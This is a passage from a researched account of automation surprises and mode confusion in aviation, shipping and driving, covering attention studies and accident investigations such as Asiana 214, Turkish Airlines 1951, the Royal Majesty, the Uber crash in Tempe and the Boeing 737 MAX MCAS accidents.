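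*NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) describes a computer model of attention that combines expectation with three other influences on where people look: how conspicuous a signal is, how much effort it takes to look at it, and how valuable the information is. A few changed letters are not very conspicuous, for example, and a pilot busy with the keypad has to look up to see them. The part of the model that predicts where people look had a correlation of 0.85 with where pilots looked in a 747 cockpit. In a simpler simulator, the full model's predictions of how quickly and accurately pilots would notice new mode annunciations had correlations above 0.95 with the results across the conditions tested. The model can therefore help compare displays, but it cannot predict whether a particular pilot will notice a particular change.

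Pilots also miss many other kinds of unexpected event. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 25 simulator studies of events such as warning lights, severe weather alerts and aircraft blocking a runway. Pilots missed 39 percent of the events shown inside the cockpit and 29 percent of those visible through the windows. Mode changes were not the focus, so 39 percent is not an estimate of how often pilots miss them.

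One result in the same analysis seems to conflict with an explanation based on expectation. Pilots missed half of the events outside the cockpit when the event was the first abnormal one in an experiment, but only 23 percent when they had already seen one. They missed 41 percent of the events inside the cockpit in both cases. Perhaps an earlier failure makes pilots more alert to trouble in general but doesn't help them predict which of the many cockpit indications will change next. A pilot who expects trouble could look out of the window more often and still have no reason to check the autothrottle label.

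### Discovering the change from the aircraft's behavior

Crews who miss a mode annunciation eventually learn of the mode from the aircraft's behavior. Many of the 747 pilots discovered the wrong submode this way, like the crews in Woods and Sarter's earlier studies. The label was available during cruise, but the aircraft behaved normally until it should have started its descent, so pilots relying on its behavior had no earlier warning.

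The error grows with every minute of delay. An aircraft with a ground speed of 450 knots covers 7.5 nautical miles in a minute. If it stays level when it should be on a three-degree descent, it will be about 2,400 feet too high after that minute. The crew then has to lose the extra height while finding out why the descent did not start.

Discovering a mode change late is especially harmful because the crew then tends to have the least time for the extra work of understanding the automation. As a situation becomes more serious or fast-moving, it requires more monitoring, communication and attention, which Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle.

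In *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, Nikolic and Sarter studied what pilots do once a flight starts to go wrong. Twelve airline pilots each flew a one-hour simulator flight with a second pilot who was working with the researchers. The flight included three automation tasks that were likely to cause errors or misunderstandings. Nikolic and Sarter compared each pilot's actions with an ideal sequence for detecting, diagnosing and recovering from the problem.

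*Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005) reports that pilots in a simulator generally completed the scenario successfully but, because of time pressure and gaps in their knowledge, rarely tried to diagnose the cause of the problems they met. They handled the disturbances to their flight path in very different ways. Poor feedback delayed their discovery of problems and made the problems more serious.

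Pilots are often sensible to put the aircraft back on course before investigating. But a pilot who recovers without finding the cause may learn little that helps prevent the next surprise. This could be one reason that pilots with more flight hours were no better at explaining the automation's behavior in Mauro and colleagues' study.

### Performance after a surprise

Discovering a problem late might also make it harder for pilots to think clearly. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) examined startle and surprise, which people often treat as the same reaction. Startle is a physical and emotional response to something sudden, intense and potentially threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the response to an event that does not fit a person's expectations, even a silent one.

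Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator set up as a light twin-engine aircraft. Six scenarios were meant to be startling, surprising or both, and two were meant to be neither. During each flight, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to press a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The researchers used the delay in pressing the button to measure the pilots' spare mental capacity. After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

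Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point of startle, after the researchers accounted for surprise and for differences between pilots and scenarios. Surprise had no significant separate effect. Neither startle nor surprise was significantly related to the number of correct answers.

The scenario often mattered more. With startle and surprise ratings controlled for, pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly during an engine failure than during a normal takeoff, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower. They also responded more slowly when a wing flap failed to extend or when cargo shifted toward the tail. All three events required pilots to correct the aircraft's movement by hand, and the effects lasted throughout the 28 seconds of measurement. Performance recovered quickly after a lightning strike or the loss of the main flight display, neither of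 which required the pilot to intervene.

Surprise could still be harmful despite these results. Pilots generally slowed down most in the more surprising scenarios, but those scenarios also tended to be more startling, so the effects of surprise and startle are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may not have been complex enough to require much extra thought. The experiment also relied on the pilots' own ratings, and the pilots knew they were in no real danger.

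None of the eight scenarios involved an unexpected autopilot mode. The blank display was the closest in one respect, because it surprised the pilots without startling them much. Its effect soon faded, but the pilots could still use the backup display and the view outside, and they had no hidden rule to work out. A pilot whose autopilot has just flown through its assigned altitude may have to correct the flight path, answer a controller and find out which mode is active, all at once. In an airliner, a second pilot can share that work, although both pilots may have missed the same label.

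## Accidents after automation stopped doing part of its job

In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami became preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the autopilot's altitude hold but not its other functions, and nobody heard the altitude alert before the aircraft crashed. Gawron (2019) includes the accident in a list drawn from FAA reviews in *Automation in Aviation*.

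Something similar happened in four later accidents involving two airliners, a cruise ship and a test car. Official investigators reconstructed each in enough detail to compare what the operator believed, what the system was doing and what it displayed.

### Asiana 214: an autothrottle in HOLD

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying, who was still training on the 777, selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. In that mode the automation flies toward the altitude selected on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb.

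The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This stopped the climb, but it also put the autothrottle in HOLD mode. In HOLD, the motors that move the levers disengage and the levers stay where the pilot leaves them. The pilot did not know that the autothrottle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed.

The word "HOLD" appeared in green on the flight mode annunciator, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. Roger Cox, the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing designed the mode for convenience. It lets a pilot adjust the thrust for a while without disconnecting the autothrottle.

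The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. For much of that time the crew wanted to slow down. At 500 feet, speed and height both looked good because the aircraft had just slowed to its 137-knot target and was only slightly above the correct path. But the engines were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon an approach in that condition.

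The speed was below the target for 28 seconds before someone advanced the thrust levers. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet. The NTSB's board meeting slides, *Operational Factors*, record that the monitoring pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, then added thrust. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

All three pilots told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the approach speed. They were thinking of a real feature called "wakeup". On an approach like this one, it engages the autothrottle if the speed stays more than 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. The feature does not work in HOLD, and Informa Markets points out the paradox that an autothrottle still connected in that mode will not respond when the aircraft gets too slow, although a fully disconnected one will wake up.

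The autothrottle also returns to its speed mode when the autopilot and both flight directors are off, and this rule might have saved the aircraft by chance. Some Asiana crews had an informal habit of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight, the pilots operated the switches in an order that never left both off at once. The NTSB concluded that if both had been off together even briefly, the autothrottle would have resumed controlling the speed.

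Many other 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know the autothrottle could become dormant in this way. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about the exception, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed wakeup working but not when it would not work. One Asiana instructor had encountered the exception in flight and taught it to his students. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reports that two pilots from the trainee's class remembered the warning. The trainee nevertheless believed the autothrottle was "always working", and told investigators he was not very confident in his knowledge of the system.

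The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to go around. It cited the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it as contributing factors. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor their speed, but argued that the autothrottle should have maintained it. According to KQED, regulators in the United States and Europe had already warned Boeing about the issue.

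Cox thought the crew's misunderstanding explained only part of the accident. The day was clear, the runway was in full view, and lights beside it showed the aircraft was getting too low. The crew's wrong belief about the autothrottle explains why nobody added thrust at first, but the NTSB attributed their failure to notice the falling speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, so its pilots had little practice managing speed without it.

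### Turkish Airlines 1951: one label for two modes

On February 25, 2009, a Boeing 737-800 carrying 135 people crashed in a field 1.5 kilometers short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The main account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing the reflection of a radio signal. The left one read -8 feet while the aircraft was still on approach. The system classed this reading as valid, so no fault warning appeared and the autothrottle kept using it. The first officer was flying with the right autopilot, which used the correct height from the right altimeter.

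Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path, the normal line of descent to the runway. To get down to it, the crew selected vertical speed mode. The autothrottle then entered "retard flare", a mode that normally cuts thrust to idle just before touchdown, because the measured height was below 27 feet, the flaps were extended beyond 12.5 degrees, and the aircraft was no longer holding a selected altitude. The thrust levers moved back to idle even though the aircraft was at almost 2,000 feet. As the speed fell, the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain lift and stay on the glide path.

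The annunciator displayed "RETARD" when it should have displayed "MCP SPD", the label for holding the speed selected on the mode control panel. "RETARD" was accurate, because the autothrottle was in retard flare, but the 737 uses the same label for retard descent. Both modes move the levers to idle. After retard descent does so, the autothrottle changes to a mode in which pilots can set thrust by hand, whereas in retard flare it pulls the levers back to idle whenever a pilot pushes them forward and lets go. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, which the Dutch board commissioned, Dekker (2009) argues that the label made the autothrottle appear to be doing what the crew had asked.

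For about 75 seconds, the crew needed idle thrust because they had to descend and slow down at the same time. The problem became visible only when the speed fell below the selected 144 knots and the levers did not move forward. Dekker calls this a non-event, because the crew had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing down and that the label had not changed, rather than spot odd behavior.

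The crew had 24 seconds to notice it before the stall warning. They spent most of that time on the landing checklist, which was running late because of the steep descent to the glide path. When the captain called out 500 feet, the airspeed, shown on the same display as the altitude, was about 125 knots, 19 below the selected value. The frame around the airspeed turned amber and began to flash nine seconds before the stall warning.

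The pilots knew about the faulty altimeter. It had set off several landing gear warnings, and the captain had remarked on it. A third pilot, assisting because the first officer was in training, mentioned it again about 70 seconds before the stall warning. But no manual or course available to them explained that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. Dekker infers that they thought using the right autopilot had isolated them from the fault. Nobody could ask them, but their training would have supported that belief.

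The mode surprised the crew again during the recovery. The stall warning began at 460 feet and 107 knots. The first officer apparently pushed the thrust levers just over halfway forward, then let go as the captain took control. The autothrottle returned the levers to idle in about a second. One of the pilots disconnected it soon afterward, but nobody selected full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. The aircraft stalled between 400 and 450 feet above the ground, and recovering from a stall takes about 500 to 800 feet. Simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the flight.

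The Dutch board concluded that the accident required the combination of the altimeter fault, the approach from above, the failure to monitor airspeed and the poor recovery. It also found that the crew should have gone around at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet set up to land. Dekker put more weight on the design and the documentation. He criticized the manufacturer's advice after the accident, which in his view amounted to telling pilots to "stare harder" at the automation while a single failure could still cause another crash. The encyclopedia article *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 New York Times investigation claiming that the board had played down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials.

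Boeing had examined the hazard in 2004, after the same fault triggered retard flare at 2,100 feet on one flight and 1,200 feet on another. It concluded that pilots had enough warning to step in. Some evidence supports that view. Code7700's *The human to engine interface* reports that two other crews had the same problem on the same aircraft in the 48 hours before the accident, and noticed both the label and the falling speed. But the Dutch Safety Board found that crews in two such incidents had not reported them because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground, so the next crew did not learn from their recoveries.

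### The Royal Majesty: a position that was only an estimate

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, Massachusetts. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt. The officers thought the ship was about 17 miles from where it went aground, an error that the NTSB's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces to a cable.

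Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning and estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for wind and current. The autopilot was supposed to correct for both by comparing the ship's position with the planned route, but it continued to steer by the GPS unit's estimates, which stayed on the route while the ship drifted west of it.

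The autopilot had a check that might have caught the error. It compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if they differed too much. Once the GPS unit was also using dead reckoning, the two estimates agreed. The unit marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that marker.

When the GPS unit lost the satellite signal, it beeped for about a second. It then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) in small letters beside the position. None of the officers noticed the letters during the roughly 33 hours that followed. The ship drifted slowly, by about half a mile an hour on average, and never did anything sudden that might have made them look.

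The crew had other evidence of the error. The ship had a second navigation system, Loran-C, that did not rely on satellites, and comparing the two would have exposed it. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected one and mistook it for the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, when it marked a wreck. The next officer on watch failed to find another buoy but told the captain he had seen it, and he did not change course when lookouts reported unexpected lights and discolored water ahead.

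The NTSB attributed the grounding to the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's inadequate training, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on those last cues. Checking a position against an independent source is basic seamanship, so the officers had an opportunity that the Amsterdam crew did not. But the GPS unit had been reliable, and the display showed estimated positions in the same large digits as measured ones, so the officers had little reason to doubt it.

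### Tempe: one second without braking

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

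The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching between these several times. At each change it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that hard braking was needed.

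The car then did not brake for one second, long enough to travel about 59 feet at 40 miles an hour. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to respond, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded and the car began to slow gently only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

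The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip. She looked up about a second before the collision and grabbed the steering wheel almost at impact. She was evidently relying on the car to handle the road, though the data do not record what she believed about its emergency braking. To prevent conflicts with the test software, Uber had also disabled the automatic braking system installed by Volvo, the car's manufacturer.

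The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, which develops when automation works well for long periods. Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash. An attentive operator might have seen Herzberg in time without any alert, so the missing alert mattered mainly because the operator, who was meant to compensate for it, was not watching the road.

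### How silent were these failures?

People often call accidents like these silent failures, but three of the four systems displayed the mode they were in.

| Accident | What the system displayed | How long the mismatch lasted | Which kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | "HOLD" in green | 70 seconds at idle, including most of the 28 seconds below target speed | Signalled weakly, and many pilots would not have understood it |
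| Turkish Airlines 1951 | "RETARD", with no warning of the altimeter fault | Nearly 100 seconds, the last 24 below the selected speed | An ambiguous signal, an unsignalled fault and an undocumented dependence |
| Royal Majesty | A one-second beep, then "DR" and "SOL" in small letters | About 33 hours | Signalled weakly |
| Tempe | Nothing until 0.2 seconds before impact | One second of withheld braking, after more than four seconds of wrong predictions | Not signalled |

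Only the withheld braking at Tempe was completely silent, and the silence lasted only a second. The Amsterdam accident is the hardest to classify because the altimeter fault was not annunciated but the mode it triggered was, and the crew had no document explaining how the two were connected. This resembles the case in which the operator was never told a function existed, except that the missing information concerned a sensor rather than a whole function.

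Asiana's training slides left out the wakeup exception, but at least one instructor taught it. Whether a pilot knew about it depended on who had taught the class and what the pilot remembered. An airline cannot rely on knowledge passed on this way.

A louder, longer alarm would probably have helped the Royal Majesty's officers, who had hours to investigate it. A more conspicuous "RETARD" could have reassured the Amsterdam crew, because the word matched what they thought they had asked for. In Tempe, an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have left a distracted operator only 1.2 seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake.

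Both airliners also displayed their airspeed throughout, so the loss of speed should have been easier to notice than the mode, but the crews checked too late. On each approach, the automation stopped controlling speed while the aircraft was supposed to be slowing down, and the speed looked right until shortly before it became dangerous.

### Silent failures in driver assistance

Many cars now have Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed together while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. If such a system fails to detect a pedestrian, it may drive on in the same mode, with the same symbols on the dashboard and no mode change to announce. The driver has to notice the hazard and realize that the car will not respond to it.

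Showing drivers what the car has detected might make such a failure easier to spot. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this with 48 licensed drivers in a moving simulator. Each drove a city route and encountered six silent failures, in which the car gave no alarm. Each failure involved a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle or a parked car pulling out. The hazard was visible from the start in three of the failures and hidden at first in the other three.

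The researchers divided the drivers among four versions of a display projected onto the view ahead. One group saw no added information. A second saw colored boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line marking its planned path, and the fourth saw both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the line ran through the hazard, or both. Half of each group drove by day and half at night, so each combination of display and lighting had only six drivers.

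Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analyzed, with an average of about 1.1 seconds to spare. They had roughly one second more when the hazard was visible from the start, and about 0.6 seconds less at night than during the day. Lighting and visibility affected takeovers more clearly than the displays did.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect. Drivers with any of the three displays rated their awareness of the situation higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. Boxes alone raised these ratings the most, by 0.6 points over no display and 0.45 points over the combined display, on a questionnaire with an average score of 5.2. The researchers suggest that boxes and a path together may have given drivers too much to look at.

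The indirect effect is weaker evidence than it might seem, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard. A successful takeover could have raised the rating, rather than greater awareness leading to a successful takeover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias such ratings. They also describe awareness as higher at night in their discussion, but their statistical results show that it was lower.

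Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the system about 16 points more than those with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it about 21 points more. The average trust score was 46. Drivers gave every rating after the system had failed, so a display can apparently raise trust in a car without directly improving the driver's response when the car makes a mistake.

The takeover rate in ordinary driving could well be lower. Participants practiced one silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to expect failures. A commuter may go months without one. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier simulator research by Louw and colleagues, which found that drivers busy with another task responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and strayed out of their lane more.

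Crashes on real roads also raise the question of whether drivers know which parts of a system are still working. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. Pressing the accelerator overrides the system's braking but leaves its steering on. The car drove through an intersection at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman who was standing beside it and seriously injuring the man with her.

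The driver testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. His mistake closely resembles the one at San Francisco, where a pilot moved the thrust levers by hand and still believed that the autothrottle would protect the aircraft's speed. The jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Because the verdict concerned legal liability, it does not establish whether a clearer display would have changed what the driver did.

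Regulators have also looked at failures in which the driver may have correctly understood the mode. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of cars running red lights or breaking other traffic laws while using the company's Full Self-Driving software. Although these complaints are not findings, some describe drivers who knew the system was on but got no warning that it was about to do something wrong.

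## Accidents in which automation meant to help worked against the crew

At San Francisco and Amsterdam, the automation had stopped doing a job that the pilots thought it was still doing. Automation can also act when the crew believes it is off or doesn't know it exists. The pilots may then struggle against a system meant to help them.

In the worst cases, crews struggled against the automation for control of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at an airliner's tail. Pushing or pulling the control column moves the elevator, a hinged section along the stabilizer's rear edge. Holding the elevator in one position for long is tiring, so a pilot or the autopilot can tilt the whole stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its pitch with no force on the column. Pilots call this trimming. Because the stabilizer is much larger than the elevator, a pilot may not be able to counter it with the column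 if it tilts too far.

### Interflug at Moscow: pushing against the autopilot

On February 11, 1991, an Airbus A310 of the East German airline Interflug was about to land at Moscow with 109 people on board when a controller told the crew to go around because the runway was not clear. The pilots pressed the buttons for go-around mode, and the aircraft began to climb. After 41 seconds, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing that this would disconnect the autopilot. In go-around mode, however, the pilots had to press a separate button to disconnect it.

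The captain's push lowered the nose, so the aircraft was no longer climbing as go-around mode required. The autopilot corrected this by tilting the stabilizer to bring the nose up. The captain then had to push harder to lower the nose, and the autopilot responded with more nose-up trim.

The elevator returns to neutral when a pilot stops pushing, but the stabilizer stays where the autopilot left it. While the pilot keeps pushing, the opposing forces partly cancel, so the flight path may not show how badly out of trim the aircraft is.

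When the Interflug aircraft reached the altitude selected for the go-around, the autopilot disconnected because of the force on the column. The pilots missed both the disconnection and the alerts. With the stabilizer set nose-up and the engines at takeoff thrust, the aircraft climbed almost vertically, stalled at 5,580 feet and dived below 1,500 feet. It stalled three more times, once after climbing to 7,355 feet. The pilots regained control after just over six minutes, when they reduced thrust and changed the trim without meaning to. Everyone was wearing a seat belt, and nobody was hurt.

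German investigators found no technical fault in the aircraft and concluded that the pilots had not understood the autopilot's behavior in go-around mode. The captain had flown 5,669 hours on the Il-18, an older turboprop, and only 730 on the A310.

### China Airlines 140: go-around mode by accident

Three years later, a similar conflict killed 264 of the 271 people on a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya, Japan. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) describes this sequence on April 26, 1994:

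1. While flying the approach by hand, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which was easy to catch during normal use of the thrust levers. The flight director changed to go-around mode, thrust increased, and the aircraft rose above the glide path.
2. The crew engaged the autopilots without leaving go-around mode.
3. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the column forward against strong resistance. The autopilot moved the stabilizer to its full nose-up position.
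4. The angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, increased. A protection function called alpha floor responded by adding thrust.
5. The captain took over and decided to abandon the landing. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

Alpha floor made the conflict worse by increasing thrust. Extra thrust normally helps prevent a stall, but with engines mounted below the wings, it also pushes the nose up. The stabilizer was already at its nose-up limit, so the added thrust pitched the aircraft up sharply and left the crew less time to recover.

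The manual described go-around mode and the autopilot's override behavior, but the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found the descriptions unclear and concluded that neither pilot understood them well enough. Two weeks after the crash, Japanese regulators reminded another A300-600 operator of a caution in its manual that the autopilot would keep trimming against a pilot who overrode it. The aircraft had no warning that directly alerted the crew to the growing trim problem.

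Airbus had already issued a modification that made the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode if a pilot pushed or pulled hard enough on the column above 400 feet. Airbus classed it as "Recommended", and China Airlines planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair. A week after the crash, Taiwan's regulator ordered the airline to install it promptly. French and US regulators later made it compulsory for other operators, and Airbus reclassified it as "Mandatory" in December 1994.

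The NTSB wanted the autopilot to disconnect at any altitude and in any mode, and wanted a clear alert whenever the stabilizer moved. Easy disconnection is also risky, as the Eastern L-1011 accident near Miami showed.

The commission recommended better training but doubted that training alone could solve the problem. It argued that people think less clearly in emergencies and that routine training can only partly prepare them for functions they rarely use. It asked French regulators to review the design of the automation with those limits in mind.

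### Why Boeing added MCAS

Most Boeing 737 MAX pilots did not know about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) until after an aircraft had crashed, whereas the Interflug and China Airlines crews knew that their aircraft had an autopilot. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the history of MCAS through internal emails, test records and interviews. Democratic staff wrote the report and judged Boeing and the FAA harshly, but much of their evidence comes from Boeing documents.

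In 2011, Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines farther forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. In a tight, high-speed turn required for certification, test pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back. The rules required the resistance to change smoothly.

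Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, software that tilted the stabilizer to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, so it acted while a pilot was flying by hand.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would lower the nose even if the aircraft was flying normally. Bird strikes and equipment on the ground can damage these sensors. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

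Boeing had already used a safer version on the KC-46, a refueling tanker for the US Air Force.

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors supplying MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Stabilizer movement | Once per activation | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| Authority to lower the nose | Limited, which made it easier to counter | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement |
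| How pilots could turn it off | Pull back on the control column | Carry out the runaway stabilizer procedure |

### How its authority grew

The original MAX version could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds too. Slower air produces less force on the tail, so the stabilizer has to tilt further to have the same effect. On March 30, 2016, Boeing's program leaders approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees.

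Boeing engineers had raised concerns about MCAS's main weaknesses before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. After a test pilot found MCAS countering his attempts to trim, an engineer wrote that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim, but did not consider this a safety issue. Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign the system to handle false readings.

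The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, later told committee staff that he had not known it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA also lacked full information. Boeing told FAA staff about the expanded speed range in some communications, and FAA personnel saw the new version in flight tests, but Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the new version. An international panel of regulators that reviewed the certification found that separate groups had each received only some of the information about MCAS. The panel thought a fuller explanation would probably have led the FAA to examine whether the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

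### Why pilots did not know about MCAS

About three hours after the March 2016 meeting that approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove the system from the pilots' operations manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight conditions. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed to the request. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about the redesign.

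Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, gave a broader justification in 2019, saying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, without extra detail about how each system works. This principle is reasonable because pilots cannot memorize every line of software, and long manuals can make essential information harder to find.

Internal records show that Boeing also had commercial reasons. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX after no more than computer-based lessons or similar instruction, without simulator time. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact." They planned to use the name internally but describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moves the stabilizer. An entry in Boeing's tracking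 database listed the cost of changing manuals and training as a reason to consider dropping the name.

Boeing says it did not hide MCAS and repeatedly told regulators and customers about the system by name, describing it as new. There is evidence for this, such as a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines that had two slides about MCAS, although the information did not reach the airline's pilots. The committee acknowledged that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and said it was difficult to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgment.

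Boeing's technical justification was wrong, whatever its motives. The claim that MCAS operated only in unusual conditions was true only while its angle-of-attack sensor worked, because MCAS responded to the measured angle, which could be very different from the actual one. A faulty sensor could activate it shortly after an ordinary takeoff, once the crew retracted the flaps.

In 2012, Boeing considered a cockpit light that would come on when MCAS failed to activate, but dropped it because an existing Speed Trim light would cover the same fault. The proposed light would have stayed off in both accidents, since MCAS activated when it should not have, but it would have shown pilots that the system existed.

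### What the two crews faced

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The false reading set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced incorrect airspeed and altitude displays. MCAS began lowering the nose once the flaps were up. It activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

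No cockpit alert showed the pilots that MCAS was active. The trim wheels beside them turned as the stabilizer moved, but Speed Trim also turns those wheels. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its activity for Speed Trim, even though MCAS moves the stabilizer faster.

The crew also lacked an alert, meant to be standard on every MAX, that should have appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had identified the problem by August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash. The alert would not have referred to MCAS, but it could have drawn the crew's attention to the faulty sensor.

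Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Another false angle-of-attack reading had activated MCAS four times. The crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

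The Ethiopian pilots were in a different position from the Lion Air crew because Boeing had sent airlines a description of MCAS on November 10, 2018. Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air accident, on November 6, and the FAA's emergency directive a day later had not mentioned the system by name.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing expected pilots to treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a known failure in which the trim motor drives the stabilizer toward one end of its range. Pilots practice responding to this failure by switching off the electric trim. Boeing assumed they would recognize the problem and respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The international panel found no studies to support the guidance.

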